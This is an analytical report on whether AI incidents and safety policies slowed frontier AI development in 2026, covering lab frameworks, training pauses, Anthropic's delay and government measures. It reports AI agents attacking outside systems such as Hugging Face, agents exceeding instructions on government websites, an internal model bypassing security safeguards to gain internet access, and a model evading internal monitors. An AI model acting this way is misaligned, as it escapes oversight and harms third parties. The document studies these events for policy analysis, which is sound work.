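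The clause about rivals matters more. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the clause, but the least careful developer could still lower the others' standards. Google also wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

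Of these texts, OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to an unconditional promise. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by deciding what is good enough. Neither company's published policy now promises both to stop regardless of what rivals do and to stay stopped until someone outside the company agrees that it is safe to continue. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would also be making that judgement itself.

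### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. Tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write programs to exploit them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but let other work continue.

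On 18 August, many of these activities were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the test result was not the only cause. The large run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. Experts had seen it take over a computer through a hardened browser, starting from a single web page. OpenAI judged that the safeguards were now sufficient and released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities first, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber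 tools* (2026) notes that the limits also prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities, as OpenAI acknowledged.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. Taken literally, "halt further development" meant that all work on Astra would stop until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and that the work it allowed to continue met its new requirements. Either way, this weeks-long interruption is the clearest case so far of a dangerous test result holding up development.

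### Protection, or permission to continue?

If the policies were meant to protect people from particular models, there is a fairly strong case that they worked. The companies tested for dangers before anyone had been harmed and added safeguards while the evidence was still uncertain. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent for that reason. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts aimed at getting help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The expense of the safeguards also suggests that they aren't just for show. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

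The sceptics' best evidence is that every model discussed here that reached a threshold in 2025 went on sale with safeguards, and training continued. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI does not specify how certain it must be that safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, discloses that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI took this seriously, but it also had evidence that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor, and it released the model.

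Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, just before the framework's hardest test. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The two readings are compatible, because a safeguard can both make a model less dangerous and speed up its release. Once Anthropic had a working filter, it no longer had a reason to hold back Opus 4. The policy probably did little to slow development, but the threat of a pause may be why the filter was ready. Anthropic itself counts this "forcing function" among the old policy's successes. If the threat did have this effect, weakening the promise to pause does harm that would show only later, when a model reaches a threshold and its safeguards are not finished.

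How much that matters depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks good if its approaches can solve the problems of AI safety, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. Those approaches can solve the problem of filtering weapons requests. Nobody has yet shown that they can control a model that can deceive its monitors, and a company might need much more time to solve that problem than these policies have ever provided.

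By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to gain time through rules that would also bind their competitors. Anthropic, which had paused general releases of new frontier models in November, plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI has proposed a series of shared thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has not decided where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

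## What did the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a warning shot slows AI development, because the date of the attacks is known, nobody disputes that they happened, and the companies have since cited them when explaining several of their decisions.

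Over the next five months, OpenAI interrupted its training twice and Anthropic delayed its next model. The incidents therefore probably slowed frontier development, but by weeks at most, and by one estimate Anthropic's delay slowed it by only two to three days. Company leaders' statements about slowing down have changed much more than the pace of development.

### Warnings that OpenAI set aside

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures.

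OpenAI had another chance in late May. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company said it noticed early signs of the problem then and let the test continue. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster.

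According to these accounts, OpenAI changed nothing when staff warned about weak monitoring, but stopped some of its training within weeks of agents attacking other companies. That suggests it responded to harm and not to predictions of harm. The comparison is rough and a little unfair, because reporters can find someone who predicted almost any accident, but would have had nothing to write about if OpenAI had acted on a warning in time. Still, the executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason for not acting on the warnings, which is what one would expect from a company in a race.

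### Employees ask for a way to slow down

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). More employees signed later. A CNN report, which ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), linked the letter to the OpenAI incident, but the signers' stated concern is automated AI research, and they don't mention the incident.

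Collecting more than a thousand signatures at competing companies takes time, so the organisers may well have started before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack. The incident more plausibly drew attention to the letter than caused it.

The signers include people who run frontier research, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They wanted tools for slowing down but did not ask their employers to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

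### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI first interrupted training in August, because of the July incident and Astra's hacking ability. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Astra came out soon afterwards.

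The second pause followed more incidents. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Within hours it paused the training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes the September pause to an AI system's actions, but to a different incident, in which an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained internet access without permission.

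OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). But customers got its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about two months, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis was evaluating that model by November.

The pauses also have less flattering explanations. 刘 reports that some people online suspected OpenAI of using safety to excuse a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was true. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers, so OpenAI may have lost less by pausing then than it would have at other times.

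Even so, the safety explanation is probably mostly true. The September pause came within hours of an embarrassing disclosure, which would be a strange coincidence if a chip shortage had caused it. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to go faster. Its revenue grew by 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and 刘 reports that some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up.

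The effect on the frontier was still small. Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so even if every developer had stopped all work for two weeks, the index would have been held back by only about half a point, and OpenAI stopped only some of its own work.

Several people who might have raised the next internal warning have since left OpenAI. David Robinson, who helped write the company's framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI dismissed them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled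 sensitive information.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In a September essay, Dario Amodei became the first head of a frontier developer to argue at length for slowing his own industry. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

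Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. In the formal models of racing, an incident gives every developer a reason to slow down only if they all see it as evidence about their own methods. Amodei publicly took that view, although blaming OpenAI alone would have made Anthropic look better.

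He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
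- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. This step doesn't slow anyone down by itself, but without it the other two would depend on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can sustain restraint more easily if each finds out quickly when the other abandons it.

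Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He argues that developers would not have known what to do with the time, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

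This is a good argument about alignment research, since it is hard to study deception in a model that can't deceive. But the people who signed the 2023 letter also wanted shared safety rules and independent auditors, and developers could have started on those without more capable models. Amodei's own first step is a form of auditing. If the companies had spent six months of 2023 setting up audits, outside evaluators might have been inside OpenAI when its employees sent their emails.

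His argument also implies that slowing down is most useful during a short period, after models become capable enough to study and before they can cause a catastrophe. A warning shot is a sign that this period has begun. Amodei estimates that it might last less than a year unless developers slow down.

### Altman, Musk and the antitrust problem

Altman had already accepted part of this. When OpenAI paused training in August, he wrote that the whole field would need to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports. By 11 September he had told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. A company that keeps having to interrupt its training has an obvious interest in its competitors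 stopping too, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

Such an arrangement might be illegal, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company that slows down on its own is not making an agreement, but two companies that promise each other to hold back better models might be breaking the law, because their customers would get a worse product than they would under competition.

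On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). By including SpaceXAI, they treat Musk as another supporter of a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

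Both have a point. No company needs a waiver to monitor its own agents or pause its own training, and OpenAI did both. But in many of the formal models, rivals who fear the same disaster will wait only if each trusts the other to wait too. The simplest way to build that trust is to talk and make promises, and the lawsuit makes both riskier. If a court accepted public statements as sufficient proof of an agreement, even calling for a slowdown could be legally risky.

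A government can get around the antitrust problem by ordering all the companies to slow down, or by bringing them together itself, as the White House did for a voluntary accord that several of them signed on 29 September. Regulators can also explain in advance which kinds of cooperation they would allow. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

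The executives have continued to publish their views despite the lawsuit. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, and later that day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Such a limit would determine where development eventually stops, but would not necessarily slow it before then.

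### What Anthropic did in November

In the second essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the general pace of the frontier. He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for the law, two of which could slow development directly:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
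- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable.

The pretraining delay does not affect models already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety work. Even if they did safety work only during the six-week delay, they would contribute at least 11 person-years of work. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

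The transfers make it harder to dismiss the delay as an ordinary gap between training runs, since a company would not need to move its capability researchers just to look cautious. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that the public announcement is a safeguard, because an employee would probably expose it if it were false.

### Did the incidents cause the delay?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. If he is right, the delay is not evidence that warning signs slow development.

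Amodei was probably denying only that something had gone wrong at Anthropic, which readers would wonder about when an AI company suddenly stops a training run. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Two months earlier, he had named the OpenAI incident as one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. The incident could therefore have led Anthropic to raise its standard, which could have caused the delay.

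| Pause | What stopped | Reason the company gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The July incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | The need for additional safeguards | Until OpenAI was confident in them |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of safety, and no incident | At least six weeks |

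Still, an indirect cause is hard to separate from the others. Amodei's other reason, the acceleration of AI research, might have persuaded him without any incident. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post observes that OpenAI had been slowed by roughly as much that autumn, and suggests that Anthropic may worry less than before about Chinese competitors catching up. Both would make a delay easier for Anthropic to accept. If the commenter is right, the July incident may have slowed Anthropic partly by slowing its closest rival.

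OpenAI's two pauses are therefore much better evidence for the effect of incidents. They came soon after the incidents, and in August OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack as one of the causes. The evidence from Anthropic is weaker, but it suggests that an incident at one company can affect another that was not involved.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for companies as closely matched as the American developers. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is much smaller, at two to three days, mainly because the forecasters assume that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

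A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that the delayed model would make Anthropic's researchers faster by a fraction g. Because of the delay, they spend an extra 42 days working at their old speed. That puts them behind by the equivalent of 42g days at the old speed, and they catch up at the new, faster speed. The final delay is

42 × g / (1 + g) days

If the new model would speed up research by 5 percent, the six weeks set research back by two days. At 8 percent, the delay is about three days, and it reaches three weeks only if the new model would double the speed of research. The AI Futures Project's calculation is more elaborate, but its estimate is about what one would get if the next model were only a little more useful to researchers than the current one.

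The loss may be even smaller than this estimate, because Anthropic can use what it learns during the six weeks. The run that starts in January should produce a somewhat better model than one started in November would have. But the estimate covers only the pretraining delay, and moving more than 100 people away from capability work should also slow research.

The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it would apply to each new model. In Lifland's model, if developers kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The second delay is longer because more new models come before that milestone. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first milestone by about two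 months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

These are medians of very wide ranges. The longer wait has that large an effect only if it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Anthropic's wait applies only to its own models, and only to those that advance the frontier.

The six-week delay still has some value, because better security could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards, so it is worth having the security in place before training starts. But the delay does very little to slow frontier AI development.

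### Should they stop altogether?

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a unilateral slowdown is not enough and the two countries need a deal. Stopping first would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

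Amodei opposes stopping AI development. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they make the right choices. He also argues that the benefits are very large, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that Anthropic sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but not against everyone stopping. It also depends on Anthropic being right that it is more careful than its competitors, and the founders of several of those competitors believed the same about themselves.

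Despite their opposing slogans, both sides want an international agreement and neither would let China win. They mainly disagree about how long alignment will take. Pacing might work if a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, but it would mostly postpone the problem if alignment takes many years.

Amodei's plan calls for an extra year or two, but he says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers alone slowed down by a year or two, they would lose their lead, so he also needs to slow China through controls on chip exports or an agreement. The weakness of the AI Futures Project's plan is that a pause could use up part of the American lead and get nothing in return.

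Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to a different part of Amodei's strategy. Amodei says Anthropic leads by example. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company at the front and that being at the front speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that competitors also copy the haste, and that a company can set an example from second place. He thinks spreading Anthropic's practices doesn't justify speeding up the field, because even those practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

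### Investors kept buying

The summer's incidents did not frighten investors away from Anthropic. On 19 November it held the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reports that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

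Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later, so the offering price is little evidence of what investors thought of it. The later share price is slightly better evidence. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering but stood about 45 percent above it on 4 December, four days after the announcement. Much else could have moved the price in those two weeks, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it is hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for it.

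The Chinese financial outlet that published 刘's article reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra voting rights before the share sale, to help them withstand pressure from shareholders. With enough votes, the founders could refuse if investors later demanded more speed, but they could just as easily speed up against shareholders' wishes.

OpenAI's investors had more to complain about, but the complaints that became public were about growth. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The September pause is not an obvious cause, because customers pay for models that are already on sale.

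Investors stayed calm about Anthropic's delay, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that pressure from investors will keep companies from being careful. But they may have stayed calm because a six-week delay hardly affects a company's value, just as it hardly matters in the AI Futures Project's estimate. No developer has yet announced a pause long enough to cost its shareholders much.

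## Have governments answered AI warnings by slowing development?

By December 2026, no government had ordered frontier developers to slow down. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival, but a government can prevent this within its own borders by making every company pause together. Governments have mostly asked developers to test their models and report the results, while also helping them build faster. The main exceptions are US limits on chip sales, which slow only China, and local votes against data centres, which have little to do with warnings about AI.

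### The measures of 2023 to 2025

This table sorts the main measures by what their texts require, because their titles and launch speeches can be misleading.

| Measure | What the text requires | Type | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Reports to the government on the largest training runs and their safety tests | Information | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
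| SB 1047, a California bill | No release of a very large model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm | Slows release if a model fails | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, a California law | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Information | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, a New York law | Much the same as SB 53 | Information | Takes effect in January 2027 |
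| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Testing, with a power to withdraw models | In force since August 2025 |
| US export controls on AI chips | A licence to sell advanced chips to China | Slows China | In force, but looser since late 2025 |
| Genesis Mission, a US federal programme | Cooperation between national laboratories, companies and universities on AI | Speeds up | Launched in November 2025 |

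International summits produced promises but no rules. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test models, but the institutes relied on companies to give them access voluntarily and could not block a release. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

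The strongest promise came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies set themselves. Nobody could enforce the promise. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even a mild joint statement.

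SB 1047 came closest to slowing frontier development by law. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed it partly because it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Later models lend his objection some support. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, uses the same threshold. Many of the best models of 2026 may therefore fall outside its definition of a frontier model, though a company that has trained even one larger model still has some duties under the law.

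New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The governor signed it only after legislative leaders agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to California's. Both states dropped the provision that could have held back a model but kept the reporting requirements.

The EU has the strongest power of this kind. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer or order the model off the European market. That could delay a European release, but it would not stop an American company from continuing to train the model at home. The EU has also postponed other duties in the AI Act, which cover uses of AI such as screening job applicants, from August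 2026 to December 2027 or later. The postponement helps businesses that use AI but has little effect on how fast the best models improve.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 because of military rivalry. ChatGPT had not yet come out, so the restrictions cannot be a response to the warnings that followed it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

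Meanwhile, the US government was trying to speed up its own AI industry. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI systems, as VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI* describes, and another to speed up permits for data centres. New India Abroad's *Trump launches ‘genesis mission’ to drive AI-led US innovation* reports that the White House called the Genesis Mission a "historic national effort" to accelerate American leadership in AI.

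### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they agreed to establish:

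- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalty and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

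The accord is one of the testing measures. It does not limit how fast capabilities may grow, and no test result would require a company to stop training. A company that finds a problem must fix it but may keep training in the meantime. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul promise of 2024, which five of the six companies had signed.

Outside audits could still make slowing down easier later, if they let each company see when a rival had stopped. But the auditors in the accord report to the company's own board, so rivals and the government would not necessarily learn what the auditors find. Amodei's proposal would go further by letting embedded evaluators report incidents to others.

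The signatories and their critics disagree about what comes next. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions open.

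Two months later, the accord was still the federal government's main response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic delayed a training run in November on its own initiative, while Amodei was still asking for a law.

### One objection in the Senate

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

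Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, wanted a role for "independent judges", and said federal standards also had to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. Senators never voted on the bill, so its failure doesn't show that most of them opposed it.

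Even if the 45-day rule had passed, it might have delayed releases without slowing development much, because a developer could have used the new model for its own research while the board examined it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would prevent that use.

A different Senate draft would have gone further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cruz was also working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that both senators said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated by this and that a committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the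 new Congress.

Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own bill, and a third, Republican John Kennedy, proposed an AI "kill switch" bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these bills. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. None of the bills had become law by early December.

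### A bill to ban superintelligence

The only federal proposal that would certainly slow development came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules and can review models. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

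The ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches people would therefore count as superintelligence, a word most people use for something far beyond human ability. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A court might well disagree, but a developer facing prison would probably avoid research that came close to the definition, so the bill could stop more research than its title suggests.

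Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). These employees went further than the signers of the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, who had asked only for the tools to slow down.

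Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Its sponsors are still pushing for limits on AI, though somewhat different ones. Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause and a ban.

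### A hotline, but no brakes

Limits on American companies would not apply to Chinese ones, and each government can cite the lack of limits on the other's companies as a reason not to act first. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in Washington in late September. Xi called for keeping AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

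Accounts differ on how much Trump and Xi agreed to. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports an agreement to create a channel, in effect a hotline for AI incidents. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) describes only a plan to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents, and quotes the US trade representative as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". On either account, neither country has to slow down. A hotline could usefully keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not show either side how far ahead the other was or whether it had stopped development.

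Trump ruled out further cooperation with China on AI as soon as the summit was over. On 26 September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to climate change, which he called a hoax. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not cooperating: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said that working with Xi on AI governance would hurt American companies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global AI rules at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi again asked for coordination on safety.

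A large lead could equally be a reason to pause, as it is in the model by Roussel and colleagues if the leading state fears losing control enough. Trump's comparison with climate change suggests that he considers the danger small. If he does, the model predicts that he would race however large the lead. His comparison also suggests that a warning can reach a head of government and have no effect because they don't believe it.

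Xi's appeals for cooperation are not strong evidence that China would hold back. The country that is behind gains the most if the country ahead slows down, and it can call for cooperation without giving anything up. A concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, would be better evidence. The United States has refused to negotiate over such concessions, so nobody knows whether China would agree to them.

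### Why governments prefer speed

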